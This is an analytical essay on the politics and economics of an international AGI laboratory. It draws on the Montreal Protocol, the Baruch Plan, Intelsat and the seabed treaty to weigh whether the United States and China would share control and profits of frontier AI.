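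A complete phase-out cost more but was still cheap. The National Academies' *Policy Implications of Greenhouse Warming* (1992) put its cost at about $2 billion a year for the United States and $6.3 billion for the world. President Reagan, who generally disliked regulation, overruled members of his cabinet to support the treaty. The National Security Archive's *Ronald Reagan Climate Hero* (2024) credits an analysis by his economists with helping to sway the internal debate.

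American companies also wanted their rivals restrained. The United States had banned most CFC aerosols in 1978, while the main European producers had faced weaker limits. More American regulation was likely, and an international agreement would at least bind the companies' competitors too. DuPont, the largest producer, endorsed international limits in 1986 and expected to sell substitutes.

Poorer countries needed more persuading. The protocol gave those that used few CFCs an extra ten years to comply, but China and India, which expected many more of their people to buy refrigerators, stayed out. In 1990 the members agreed to create a Multilateral Fund to pay developing countries' extra costs. Its first three-year budget was $160 million, with another $80 million if China and India joined. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. Money was not the only inducement, because the protocol also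 restricted trade with non-members, but India in particular had made its membership depend on financial help. The ozone layer should recover by 2066, according to IGSD's *Montreal Protocol Is Successfully Tackling Climate Threat After Saving Ozone Layer* (2026).

So the leader acted mainly because of the danger and partly out of commercial interest, and money helped to persuade the other states. The payments were tiny compared with what the leader gained, which is encouraging for a laboratory that needs to win over many weaker states.

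The CFC precedent gives much less reason to expect the leading AI powers to give up their programmes. By the EPA's figures, the United States would have benefited from cutting CFCs even if no other country had cut them. But a country that stops frontier AI alone lets its rival take the lead, and CFCs never offered anyone a military advantage. Scientists could also measure the damage to the ozone layer, while governments have no comparable measurement of the chance that AI escapes control.

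The ratio of 170 to 1 left the EPA room for enormous errors. In the AI example, even with a 10% chance of losing everything, the gain in safety is only a little over twice what the United States gives up by joining without a dividend. If Washington thought the laboratory would cut its risk to 7% instead of 2%, it would ask for money again.

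## Offering control as well as income

The money and safety a laboratory promises depend on its members keeping their word after the national programmes have closed. If the United States offered China income, cheap use of the best models and new medicines in return for closing its programme, China might still refuse, for fear of being left with nothing if the United States later broke the agreement. In a tense enough crisis, China might even attack American data centres first.

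A government with this fear has reason to demand power sharing as well, including the physical means to shut the laboratory down. Treaties, inspectors, agreed sanctions and valuables held in escrow also make promises more believable, but only until one state gains a decisive advantage, so any safeguard has to work before then. China could also halt its programme before dismantling it, so that it could restart if the United States cheated early on.

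### The safeguards in MacAskill's plan

MacAskill's "Intelsat for AGI" has the most specific control terms of the current proposals. Members vote in proportion to their equity, and a simple majority settles most questions, so the United States could settle them alone with its 52%. Major decisions need a larger majority. These include which company develops the AI, when to deploy a model, when to release its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), whether to punish a violator, and whether to amend the treaty. A larger majority must also agree on limits to the values that developers give the AI, which should prevent it from being loyal to any one country or person.

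In the main text of his note for Forethought, a major decision requires two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the nine founders. His draft treaty leaves out the second condition. Washington can block any major decision under either version, because everyone else together holds only 48% of the votes. But if six founders have to agree, any four can block Washington. These could be Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, or the four founders from the chip supply chain.

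Without that condition, the United States needs less than 15 points of support from any other members to amend the treaty, and might not need any. Companies can buy some of the 23% of equity on sale to later members, but those shares would carry no votes. If companies bought all of it, and the treaty counted only voting shares, the United States would hold 52 of 77 votes, or 67.5%, which is enough to amend the treaty by itself.

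Special majorities protect members against a partner that exploits the rules, and MacAskill's other safeguards protect them against one that ignores the rules. Half of the laboratory's computing power would be in the United States and half in other founding countries, so a government that seized every data centre on its own soil would have at most half. The leaders of all the founding countries would have access to kill switches for the data centres. The laboratory would also encrypt the weights and give each founder a part, and nobody could unlock them unless two-thirds of the founders agreed. MacAskill says the kill switches and divided weights are there in case the United States takes over the data centres once AGI exists.

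All of these safeguards have gaps. A model has to be decrypted to run, at least inside the chips, so a government that held the building and the engineers might eventually extract the weights. MacAskill proposes dividing the weights only if this proves technically feasible. A government could also use the seized chips to train a new model, relying on what its researchers remembered. A kill switch might prevent that, unless soldiers had disconnected it first. MacAskill doesn't specify whether one founder could use the switch alone. If so, that founder might threaten to use it to win an unrelated argument. Requiring several founders to agree might delay its use until it was too late.

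These safeguards mostly protect America's allies, which is the larger problem for a bargain with China. As a later member, China would hold no part of the weights and no kill switch, and its consent would not count towards the founders' two-thirds. Even if it bought all 23% of the equity on sale and received its share of the reserve, it would hold only about 24%, well short of the third it would need to block a major decision. If America cheated only China, China would have to hope that countries such as Japan and Germany would shut down the laboratory on its behalf.

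### What control is worth to each side

The earlier two-state example gave both states the same chance of being cut off from the dividend and the models, but that chance depends partly on who controls the laboratory. If a state's chance is q, joining is worth (1 − q)(sM + A), and the break-even share becomes

s* = (N / (1 − q) − A) / M

The table uses the earlier values and four hypothetical ways of dividing control. In the first three, any gain in Beijing's security reduces Washington's.

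| Who controls the laboratory | US risk of being cut off | China's risk | US break-even share | China's break-even share | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The United States | 0% | 50% | 36.5% | 42.0% | 78.5% |
| Mostly the United States | 15% | 35% | 43.8% | 31.2% | 75.0% |
| Both equally | 25% | 25% | 50.3% | 26.3% | 76.7% |
| Neither can act alone | 10% | 10% | 41.1% | 21.1% | 62.2% |

Shifting votes from Washington to Beijing reduces the income needed to satisfy China but increases the income needed to satisfy the United States, so the total hardly changes. The total falls substantially only in the last case, where safeguards such as dividing the model weights make it harder for either state to cheat the other.

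Such safeguards also make it easier for either state to stop the laboratory from acting. If disagreements delayed products and cost the laboratory about a fifth of its income, the two states would again need about 78.5% of what remained. A laboratory that can't decide quickly might also fail to respond to a dangerous model, although if either state could pause a training run and both had to agree to resume it, a disagreement would at least leave the run paused, which is safer.

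A leading state may want control not only for protection but also for what it could do with the technology, including to its rival, and the calculation leaves this out. If an American government hoped for a strategic monopoly, letting China shut down the laboratory would end that hope, even if nobody ever cheated. Washington would then be most reluctant to give up the power that would reassure Beijing.

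### The Baruch Plan

In 1946 the United States had the world's only atomic bombs and offered, under certain conditions, to give them up to an international system of control. No leading state has come closer to proposing a single international laboratory for a technology it dominated.

Henry Stimson, the American secretary of war, had suggested a simpler trade in September 1945. The Soviet Union would refrain from atomic development, and in return the West would share the peaceful uses of atomic energy and agree not to use the bomb. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) point out in *International Control of Powerful Technology* that Stimson had not considered how anyone would check or enforce the deal.

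A government committee under Dean Acheson, with a board of advisers led by David Lilienthal, produced a much more careful plan in March 1946. The physicist Robert Oppenheimer was its main technical adviser. The advisers doubted that inspection alone could work, because most of the steps towards a bomb are also steps towards a power station, and inspectors would have to guess what the owner of a legal plant intended. They proposed an Atomic Development Authority that would own the world's uranium and run every dangerous plant, so that anyone else who ran one would be breaking the rules, whatever their intentions.

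The Authority would spread its plants across several countries, so that no single country would get everything if the system collapsed and governments seized whatever was on their soil. This resembles MacAskill's scattered data centres. It would also have gone some way towards giving the Soviet Union a route back into the race, which Stafford and Trager say a follower needs. The advisers expected that a country that seized a plant would take about a year to build enough bombs to be a serious threat, which would give the others time to respond.

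President Truman then chose Bernard Baruch, a financier whom Congress trusted, to present the American position. Baruch refused to be a "messenger boy" for other people's ideas. He left more of the mining to private companies and added punishments for violators that no member of the United Nations Security Council could veto. He presented the revised plan to the new United Nations Atomic Energy Commission on 14 June 1946.

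The speech, reproduced in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), offered other countries real benefits. The Authority would have to promote peaceful uses of atomic energy. It would license countries to run research reactors, make radioactive tracers and, to some extent, generate power, using fuel it leased to them. The United States would release its knowledge in stages and eventually dispose of its bombs. In return, the Soviet Union would have to give up its bomb programme, reveal its uranium deposits and admit foreign officials.

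#### Who would go first

The United States would stop making bombs only once the control system was working and punishments were in place, and it never set a date for doing so. But one of the Authority's first tasks would be to survey the world's uranium. Zaidi and Dafoe call this sequence a "hidden U.S. veto", because the United States could learn what the Soviet Union had and then abandon the process, having given up very little.

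Henry Wallace, Truman's secretary of commerce, made the same objection at the time. He thought the Soviet Union's only bargaining advantages were American ignorance of its scientific progress and its uranium, and that the plan required it to reveal both immediately. But the Americans had a reason to be cautious, which the science administrator Vannevar Bush pointed out. The United States had sent most of its troops home and relied on the bomb to balance the much larger Soviet army, he said, according to *The Baruch Plan*, a study for Congress (Wu, 1972). Truman told Baruch that the country should not "throw away our gun" until it was sure that others couldn't arm.

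Five days after Baruch's speech, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order. Countries would first agree to ban atomic weapons and would destroy them within three months. Methods of enforcing the ban would come later, and each country would punish its own violators. The United States would have lost its monopoly before it had any way to check whether the Soviet Union was secretly building a bomb.

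Neither order protected both sides, because only the United States had bombs. Giving them up early would have been a large concession that was hard to reverse, while the Soviet Union could easily have broken its promise in secret. Over the next two years the delegates failed to agree even on what "destruction" of a bomb meant, since the majority wanted to reuse the nuclear fuel inside it.

#### The veto and inspection

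Much of the public argument was about the veto. Baruch insisted that no country should be able to veto its own punishment. The Soviet Union, usually outnumbered at the United Nations, regarded the veto as its main protection there. Wu notes that the United States had also supported the veto a year earlier, when countries negotiated the United Nations Charter, because it would not let others send American forces to war without its consent.

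Acheson, Wallace and the columnist Walter Lippmann thought the argument was largely irrelevant, because the only punishment that mattered if a great power broke the treaty was war, and other countries could go to war whatever the Security Council decided. A voting rule could not make up for the lack of a safe way to force a great power to comply. The same would be true of a vote to punish the United States or China for leaving an AI laboratory.

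Inspection was a more serious obstacle. The Soviet Union would accept periodic visits to plants it had declared, but not permanent inspectors, and it offered almost nothing for finding hidden ones. Gromyko said international ownership would mean interference in a country's internal affairs. Zaidi and Dafoe argue that any inspection thorough enough to reassure Washington would have looked like a threat to the Soviet Union's survival. It could have shown the Americans where to bomb and would have opened a closed society to foreigners.

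Stalin did make one gesture towards international control. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, an account of documents from his archive, reports that he approved a suggestion his foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, made in November 1946 to propose permanent inspection bodies linked to the Security Council. Molotov had explained that the Americans were attacking the Soviet position because it left out international control, so the proposal may have been meant to win the argument rather than to reach a deal.

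The Commission approved a report based mainly on Baruch's proposals at the end of 1946, by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. But the Soviet Union could veto the plan in the Security Council. In 1947 the Commission added that a treaty should fix how plants and stockpiles were spread among countries, so that no country could gain a military advantage by seizing them. A Soviet directive of November 1948 dismissed a related idea, quotas for atomic production, as useless without a ban on the weapons. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, and the talks stopped that November.

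#### Why the benefits counted for so little

Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that the plan would probably have failed even with better diplomacy. Many of the Americans who backed international control were only weakly committed to it. They expected the bomb to give them influence over the Soviet Union, and General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, usually said the Soviets would need about twenty years to make their own. Baruch's team preferred no deal to one that required large concessions. By the middle of 1946 the administration was negotiating mainly to make sure the Soviet Union took the blame if the talks failed.

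The Soviet government was no more sincere. Stalin had started a crash programme to build the bomb in August 1945, and he used the talks to embarrass the United States and learn about its work. He also had reason to doubt that the Authority would be neutral. Dmitrii Skobel'tsyn, a physicist advising the Soviet delegation, expected any such body to be American in practice. Forty years later, Gromyko said he was certain that Stalin would never have given up his own bomb, and that Stalin knew Truman wouldn't give up America's.

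Against all this, the civil benefits were small and uncertain. No power station yet produced atomic electricity, though many people hoped it would be cheap. A Soviet programme would in time provide the same knowledge along with a bomb. Moscow was already getting some of that knowledge from spies in the American project and from an American report on how the project had worked, which the Soviet secret police printed in translation in 30,000 copies.

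Soviet spending on the bomb suggests that Stalin would have needed a much larger offer than a licence to run research reactors to give up an independent programme. Zaidi and Dafoe cite one historian's estimate that the Soviet programme cost more than the American one, and a separate calculation that Soviet economic output in 1946 was about 14 times the cost of the American programme. These very rough figures together imply that the Soviet Union spent at least a fourteenth of a year's output on the bomb while rebuilding from a catastrophic war.

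American leaders later offered the benefits of nuclear technology without asking for control of the bomb. President Eisenhower's Atoms for Peace programme of 1953 shared nuclear knowledge with countries that promised not to build weapons, and led to the creation of the IAEA. Summerscales (2026) reports in *The Race to Nonproliferation* that Moscow dismissed the programme as propaganda. Disarmament had become a distant aim, and both superpowers went on building bombs.

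The episode is weaker evidence against power sharing than it may seem, because the United States never offered the Soviet Union equal power. It offered a place in an organisation that America's friends would dominate, and it would have kept its own bombs until it was satisfied that other countries were complying. Zaidi and Dafoe think a deal might have been possible under very different conditions, for example if the two countries had been equal in both nuclear and conventional forces, or if Moscow had been willing to accept a junior role.

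### Intelsat

The United States did later join a successful international organisation that ran an important technology. In the early 1960s the country was behind the Soviet Union in the race to put people into space but ahead in communications satellites. President Kennedy's government wanted a quick victory, and a worldwide network would help to win over poorer countries. The telephone company AT&T was planning its own system, but it would mainly have served rich countries.

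The United States could have built the satellite network by itself. Congress created a private company, COMSAT, in 1962, and its first sale of shares raised $200 million. But according to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), a network imposed by Washington would have made poor propaganda, and the United States needed other countries' permission to put ground stations on their territory. In 1964 the United States founded Intelsat with Canada, Japan, Australia and a group of European countries.

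#### Why the allies accepted American control

Each member's votes depended on how much it was likely to use the system, which negotiators estimated from international telephone traffic. The American share began at 60.1%, and the rules kept it from falling below 50.5% however many countries joined. COMSAT also managed the network.

The United States needed another 12.5% of the votes for fourteen kinds of important decision. Canada, Japan and Australia had only 8.5% between them, so the United States had to persuade at least some Europeans. For certain urgent matters, including budgets, contracts and launches, the requirement fell to 8.5% if members still disagreed after 60 days. The Europeans could therefore delay these decisions but not block them indefinitely. In practice, members made most decisions unanimously.

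European governments considered threatening to build a rival system but realised they lacked the technology, so they negotiated as a group for the best terms they could get. Members received satellite service, a return on the money they invested, and free access to Intelsat's inventions and technical data. Their companies could win contracts in proportion to their country's investment if they matched competitors on price and quality. Benefits and limited power were enough for countries that had no good alternative and did not see the United States as an enemy.

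The Europeans also expected their position to strengthen as their technology improved. The 1964 agreement was temporary, and they accepted it partly because the United States promised to negotiate a permanent one later. The United States was willing to give up influence later because it cared most about the early choices, especially what type of satellite to use.

The permanent agreement took effect in 1973. It capped the American vote at 40%, moved management from COMSAT to Intelsat itself by 1979, and created a procedure for members to set up separate systems. Intelsat kept a near-monopoly on international satellite communications for more than a decade, then faced growing competition from regional satellites and undersea cables. Its members privatised it in 2001.

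#### Why the Soviet Union stayed out

The United States kept the original negotiations out of the United Nations, partly because it feared that the Soviet Union would delay them. It also expected poorer countries to demand one vote per country, which would have ended American control.

The Soviet Union had little reason to join Intelsat. Most of its long-distance communication was within its own borders, and it launched its first Molniya communications satellite in 1965. An American company managed Intelsat, and votes followed international telephone traffic, so the Soviet Union would have had few of them. In 1971 it set up Intersputnik with its allies and gave each member one vote, though the other members still depended on Soviet satellites. Intersputnik remained small, which Forethought counts as a success for Intelsat.

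The Soviet Union's absence hardly mattered to Intelsat, which could connect New York to Tokyo whether or not the Soviets had their own network. Nobody needed to inspect Soviet satellites. But a single AI laboratory that left out a leading state would not end the race.

### Who joined, and on what terms

The United States founded Intelsat with a guaranteed majority for itself, and offered to give up its bombs only under a system that let it keep them until the end. The Soviet Union could build both technologies itself, and did. These are only two cases, both involving the same rivals at the height of their hostility, but they fit the table above. In each, the control that made the deal attractive to the leader put off the other power able to build the technology itself.

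Intelsat also required much less of its members than the Baruch Plan did. Armed forces kept separate satellite systems, so the United States could share the civilian network without sharing its military one. Frontier AI would be much harder to split into civilian and military systems, since the same model might write business software and find weaknesses in a rival's defences. In that respect it is closer to the atomic plants of 1946, whose products could fuel either a power station or a bomb.

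MacAskill borrows Intelsat's idea of a temporary agreement. His draft treaty requires permanent arrangements within five years of the development of AGI or in 2045, whichever comes first. Intelsat's promise of a later negotiation was valuable because Europe could expect to return with better technology and more bargaining power. A country that had closed its frontier AI programme would probably be weaker in both when it returned. If AGI already existed, the state with the most control over the laboratory might no longer need that country's agreement.

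## The United States

The United States is the country most likely to dominate a single international laboratory, and also the most likely to build AGI first if there were no such laboratory. Much of the laboratory's income would come from business that American companies already have or expect to win. In accepting a dividend, the United States would therefore be taking a smaller share of something it expects to own, and what it gave up would fund most of the other countries' dividends.

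At present profits, the sums are small. If a laboratory took over OpenAI's and Anthropic's business, made $15 billion a year and gave the United States MacAskill's 52%, about $7.2 billion would go abroad. Most of that would be a return on capital that other countries had invested, and only the $1.5 billion reserve for countries in good standing would be a gift. Expected profits are much larger. KSL's *Trump says working with Xi on AI would hurt US companies*, a Reuters story from September 2026, reports that Anthropic alone was seeking a valuation of $2 trillion.

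### What Washington says it wants

In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House describes a race for global dominance and predicts that the country with the largest AI ecosystem will set the world's standards and gain both economically and militarily. *U.S.-China AI Cooperation Under Trump 2.0* (Werbach, 2025) contrasts this with the Biden administration's view of a race that America could lead but not necessarily win. A government that expects the race to go on indefinitely might trade some of its lead for safety or money, but one that expects the race to end with the winner dominating the world has much less reason to share.

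The plan does aim to spread AI to other countries, as long as it is American. An executive order issued alongside it set up a programme to export complete packages of chips, data-centre equipment, models and applications, backed by government loans and guarantees. Werbach quotes Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser, who described the aim as "maximizing tokens inferenced by American models running on American hardware". Tokens are the pieces of text a model reads and writes, so he wants as much of the world's AI use as possible to run on American technology.

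This is close to the benefit sharing that Dennis and colleagues expected from a leading state in search of customers. Washington is willing to spread access to AI, and even to subsidise it, while American companies keep the technology and the profits. But under the plan, Washington also wants to stop adversaries from "free-riding" on American innovation and investment, and the plan's supporters would probably see a dividend for China as free-riding.

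In their 2026 statements, American officials put the rivalry with China first. Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary, who leads the AI talks with Beijing, told the Economic Club of New York in June that the biggest risk in AI was China getting ahead (Seth, 2026, *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*). According to a Chinese account of the speech, he added that China was willing to discuss AI only because the United States was ahead, so the United States had to stay ahead (观察者网, 2026, *美财长大放厥词*). On that reasoning, a bargain that gave up the American lead would remove China's reason to negotiate. In September, Bessent said that if China pulled away on AI, "then nothing else would matter" (*Bessent Says it Is Imperative For The U.S. To Win*, 2026).

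### The talks with China

Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in May 2026 that their governments would hold talks on AI, and the two leaders discussed AI again at the White House on 24 September. That morning Trump wrote that he wanted to leave superintelligence "exactly where it is" and that China's position was the same, according to Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026). The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) reported that Xi sounded more open to limits.

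The White House published the results the following night in a fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). The two countries set up a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on the technology's risks and benefits, due to meet by November, and a channel for communicating about serious incidents. Berkowitz (2026) points out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would qualify or what each side would tell the other.

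Bessent said in New York on 10 November that he expected the two sides to use the dialogue to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping people in charge of them. He also wanted it to prevent misunderstandings between the two systems. But he said the countries should "harbor no illusions" about their differences, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

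Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen the following week. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed AI should never launch a major military operation without human involvement. In the same interview, reported in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he said American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. That week the US government tightened its limits on Chinese companies' use of advanced chips in overseas data centres.

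These agreements fit a prediction from early in Trump's second term. In *America First Meets Safety First*, Brundage and Werner (2025) argued that his taste for deals based on shared interests, rather than shared values, could make a limited AI agreement with China easier. In their view, both countries have an interest in preventing human extinction, but their interests conflict over the distribution of power. So far the two governments have agreed on ways to avoid accidents and misunderstandings. They have not agreed to limit what either may build, and neither has offered the other money to stop.

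Trump and Bessent give different reasons for refusing to slow down. "We can't pause", Bessent said in September, "because the Chinese won't pause." If he meant that literally, a Chinese halt that America could verify would remove his objection. On 29 September, KSL reports, Trump rejected working with Xi on governing AI because it would make it harder for American companies to build better products than their Chinese rivals. He wanted the United States to keep its lead, so Chinese restraint would not satisfy him if the United States had to give up that lead in return.

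The administration is less opposed to restrictions than Trump's language suggests. The Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which quotes Bessent's remark about pausing, describes a secret system that amounts to licensing for frontier models. The government used export controls to take Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models off the market for weeks, and OpenAI agreed to a controlled release of GPT-5.6. Washington is evidently willing to restrict American companies when it sees a danger. But it could lift those restrictions whenever it liked, which it could not do under a treaty that ended the companies' frontier work.

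### Where money and security meet

The United States already puts security ahead of money by limiting chip sales to China. Bessent says the most advanced Nvidia chip China can buy under licence is the H200, from the company's second tier. A dividend would offer Washington more of the kind of income it is already turning down.

Sales to friendly countries serve the United States' desire for both profit and influence, because every contract earns money and makes the buyer more dependent on American technology. A dividend could replace the profit but not the influence. A laboratory in which the United States had most of the votes might preserve some of that influence, which is one reason control matters so much in MacAskill's plan.

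Frontier models have both commercial and military uses, so it is hardly possible to separate the commercial and security motives for building them. Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, notes that a large enough gap in economic development would probably produce a gap in military power, even if nobody designed the AI for war. An American official may therefore want the profits from AI partly for security.

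### MacAskill's case for joining

MacAskill's note for Forethought makes the fullest argument that the United States might join an international project anyway. It argues that other countries would share the costs. Foreign researchers, who might be nervous about helping one country become wholly dominant, would be more willing to take part. American researchers who would not want to work on a purely government project might be more willing too, and they might accept stricter security. The United States would also have priority access to advanced chips, and its partners could agree to expand production and refuse to supply countries outside the deal.

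MacAskill also lists threats other countries could make if the United States went ahead alone. They could withhold chips or the machines that make them, sell to China instead, close their markets to American AI, or ban their citizens from working on it. They could start a joint programme of their own, an "Airbus for AGI". In extreme circumstances some might attack American data centres.

#### If China stays out

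The two-state example shows roughly how strong these reasons would have to be. In that example, the United States expected 41.5 units from its own programme. Suppose it forms a laboratory with its allies, China keeps racing, and the allies' help raises the chance of beating China from 0.7 to 0.85. The laboratory would then expect to earn about 48 after costs. The American 52% share is worth 25 and access to the models another 5, so joining is worth only 30. Even if the laboratory were certain to win, joining would be worth less than 34.

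Sharing costs could make joining worthwhile for the United States if AI became expensive enough. Each programme in the example costs 5. A national programme and the laboratory would each have to cost about 29, or more than 60% of what the United States expected to gain from AI before costs. But private investors have so far voluntarily paid most of the American costs, and as long as that continues, the federal government doesn't need Japan or Germany to contribute.

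Threats could also close the gap, but they would have to be severe. Allies would need to cut America's chance of leading alone from 0.7 to about 0.45, or shut it out of markets worth more than a quarter of the value of leading. A Dutch refusal to sell new chipmaking machines would not immediately stop factories that already had them. South Korea could do damage sooner by withholding memory chips. Taiwan, which makes most of the advanced processors, is not among MacAskill's founders. All of these governments also depend on American military protection, so Washington could threaten them in return.

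MacAskill replies that the threats may not need to be very credible, because the United States would not have to give up much under the plan and would still control most of what happened. That is fair for ordinary decisions, but 48% of the income is a lot to give up if China is still racing.

The arguments about talent and security also give the United States reasons both to join an international project and to stay out. MacAskill concedes that more participants could make it harder to keep the project's secrets. Bostrom thinks this could be a formidable problem for an international laboratory, even one limited to allies. The United States could lose its lead if a model were stolen, and no contribution to the laboratory's budget would make up for that.

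#### What American leaders expect

If China does join and both national programmes close, the result depends on what American leaders think AI will do. The table tests MacAskill's 52% under his two outlooks, that AI will be like electricity and that it will cause an intelligence explosion. It again values everything the United States has at 1,000 units, and it splits the second outlook by whether the leaders also fear a disaster.

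| What American leaders expect | Value of leading | Chance of leading alone | Share needed | Is 52% enough? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI matters about as much as electricity | 60 | 0.7 | 36.5% | Yes |
| An explosion, with no added danger | 95 | 0.7 | 61% | No |
| The same, with a more confident America | 95 | 0.9 | 77% | No |
| An explosion, and joining cuts the risk of disaster by 2 points | 95 | 0.7 | 41% | Yes |

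MacAskill thinks an international project is more likely if leaders expect an intelligence explosion, partly because other countries would then make more extreme threats. The table suggests this depends on whether American leaders fear the explosion as well as expect it. Leaders who expect AI to bring enormous power but don't think it could escape control are the hardest to persuade.

The present administration comes close to fitting that description. It calls the technology superintelligence, and Bessent thinks nothing else would matter if China pulled away. But Trump has called fears of AI's threat to humanity a "hoax", according to KSL. In a January 2025 remark cited by Brundage and Werner, however, he worried about AI becoming "the rabbit that gets away".

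American voters are more worried. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll in September, which KSL also reports, 73% feared that AI companies hadn't done enough to prevent serious harm, and 55% thought it would be good to slow development. A later president might share those fears. But wanting AI to slow down is very different from wanting to put the most advanced AI in a laboratory part-owned by China, and the poll results KSL gives don't cover the second.

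### Companies and investors

Shareholders in AI companies have the most to lose from a single laboratory. A company that pays the full federal corporate tax gives the government $21 of every $100 in profit, and its owners keep up to $79. If the laboratory made the same $100 under MacAskill's plan, the government would receive $52 and the companies' former owners might receive nothing. The Treasury could therefore gain from a deal in which investors lost heavily, although it would have to supply the capital that they supply now.

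The US government could compensate the owners of AI companies, but buying out Anthropic alone, at the valuation it was seeking, would cost twice as much as MacAskill's $1 trillion training run. The government might not have to pay that much, because American courts rarely order compensation for a regulation that leaves a business with some value, and a company barred from frontier training could still sell its existing models or work for the laboratory. Owners who expected little compensation would have a strong reason to lobby against the treaty before it was signed.

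The companies support some limits. More than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter in 2026 asking the government to back international efforts to "pace" the automation of AI development, and OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it. ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) reports that in September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a precautionary slowdown, and OpenAI's Sam Altman also scaled back development. But Amodei also warned that Chinese companies might pull ahead. Support for a slowdown is little evidence that the companies would support a single laboratory, which would take away all their frontier business. A slowdown that applied to everybody would let each company keep its customers and its position relative to its competitors.

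### Letting foreigners buy in

Bostrom proposes sharing the gains from AGI without closing any company. Under "open global investment", one or more corporations would develop AGI, and people and governments around the world could buy their shares. In the most developed version, a single American company leads. Even rival powers may invest, perhaps up to 20% for any one country. Some shares would carry many more votes than others, so the company could sell foreigners a claim on its profits without giving them equal control. The American government would regulate the company, but would promise not to nationalise it, impose special taxes on it or force foreign shareholders out.

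To make those promises believable, the company could put some of its data centres and model weights abroad. A group of countries might also hold cryptographic keys needed to keep the American data centres running. No single country could shut them down, but if, say, two-thirds of the group stopped sending signals, they would halt until the dispute was settled. Bostrom also hopes that rich and powerful people in many countries, including the United States, would own shares and so oppose any attempt to seize the company.

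This arrangement would suit American interests much better than a joint laboratory. Existing companies could keep their businesses, private investors could fund the research, and the company would owe most of its tax in the United States. If foreigners owned 48% of the company, Americans would get $62 of every $100 of profit, with $21 coming from corporate tax and $41 from their shares. They would get $52 from MacAskill's laboratory if it paid no tax.

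The offer of shares is a weaker inducement to China. After American corporate tax, China's 20% would bring in about $16 of every $100 of profit, and China would have to buy the shares, probably at a price that made them no better than other investments. They might still be valuable as insurance, because they would pay the most if American AI succeeded and Chinese companies lost out. But China couldn't use dividends to defend itself if Washington restricted access to the technology.

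Bostrom accepts that rivals might continue their own programmes even if they owned a good deal of the American company and trusted Washington to respect their property, though he thinks investment might make those programmes smaller or less urgent. If it became overwhelmingly clear that racing was extremely dangerous, a stake in the leading company might persuade a rival to step back. He also concedes that China might be more willing to close its programme for an intergovernmental project than for an American corporation, but he considers either outcome remote at present. His proposal is therefore more a way to share some of America's gains while the race continues than a way to end it.

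### The seabed treaty

The United States has previously refused to share the proceeds of an industry it expected to lead. In the 1970s, American companies were among those preparing to mine the deep ocean floor for rocks rich in nickel, copper, cobalt and manganese. At the time, countries were negotiating a United Nations convention on the law of the sea, which would declare the seabed beyond national control to be the "common heritage of mankind".

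The convention, finished in 1982, created an International Seabed Authority to license mining and share revenue from it. It also created the Enterprise, an international company that would mine on behalf of all the members. A private company that wanted a licence had to survey two sites of similar value and let the Authority keep one for the Enterprise or for developing countries. Companies also had to be willing to sell the Enterprise their technology on fair commercial terms if the Enterprise could not buy what it needed elsewhere. Members would finance the Enterprise's first mine through interest-free loans and loan guarantees, of which the United States would have been responsible for about a quarter.

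The United States was at first open to such payments. In 1976 Henry Kissinger, then secretary of state, offered to help finance the Enterprise. But President Reagan refused to sign the convention. He accepted most of it, but objected to the seabed rules over control as well as money. His objections included the transfer of technology, limits on production, the weakness of American influence over decisions, and other countries' ability to amend the rules later without the Senate's consent.

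A new agreement in 1994 met most of these objections. It removed the compulsory technology transfer, the production limits and the duty to finance the Enterprise's first mine, and it guaranteed the United States a seat on the Authority's council if it joined. Germany and Britain, which had also refused to sign in 1982, then joined. President Clinton signed the agreement and sent it to the Senate with the convention, but the full Senate never voted on them. Joining required a two-thirds majority, and in 2012 at least 34 senators, enough to block it, said they were opposed. Critics still objected to the Authority's powers and to a separate rule that would make the United States share up to 7% of the value of oil and gas from the outermost parts of its continental shelf.

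The Senate has never approved the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, which is discouraging for an AI treaty that would require the United States to give up much more. American negotiators had won most of what Reagan wanted, the armed forces supported joining, and nobody was yet mining the deep seabed commercially, so there was little income to lose. An AI treaty would also need the support of two-thirds of the Senate, but it would affect companies worth trillions of dollars and a technology that Washington considers vital to its security.

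The United States also lost little by staying outside the convention. Its navy continued to use the sea lanes, because the government treats most of the convention's navigation rules as customary law that applies to members and non-members alike. In April 2025 Trump ordered officials to speed up licences for mining in international waters under American law, without going through the Authority. But the United States can't get China to halt frontier AI while staying outside the treaty itself. If an American president ever wanted that halt badly enough, this would be a reason to join that the seabed regime never provided.

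## China

China should accept a smaller share of the benefits than the United States, because it is less likely to win a race. In the two-state example, it had a 0.3 chance of leading and needed 18.5% of the laboratory's income to break even, about half the American figure. Each drop of ten percentage points in its chance of leading lowers that share by 4.5 points. American limits on chip sales probably reduce China's chance of leading, and they make membership more attractive if members can buy the chips.

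Some American opponents of an AI treaty think China would like one because it is behind. Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, argue that China trails in both models and hardware, so it would gain from slowing everyone else down. They also expect it to cheat, citing its record of taking the benefits of trade agreements while avoiding the obligations. If they are right about both, China would need little in return for signing, but its signature would give little assurance that it would comply. However, its trade record is weak evidence of how it would behave under a treaty that would put foreign inspectors in data centres.

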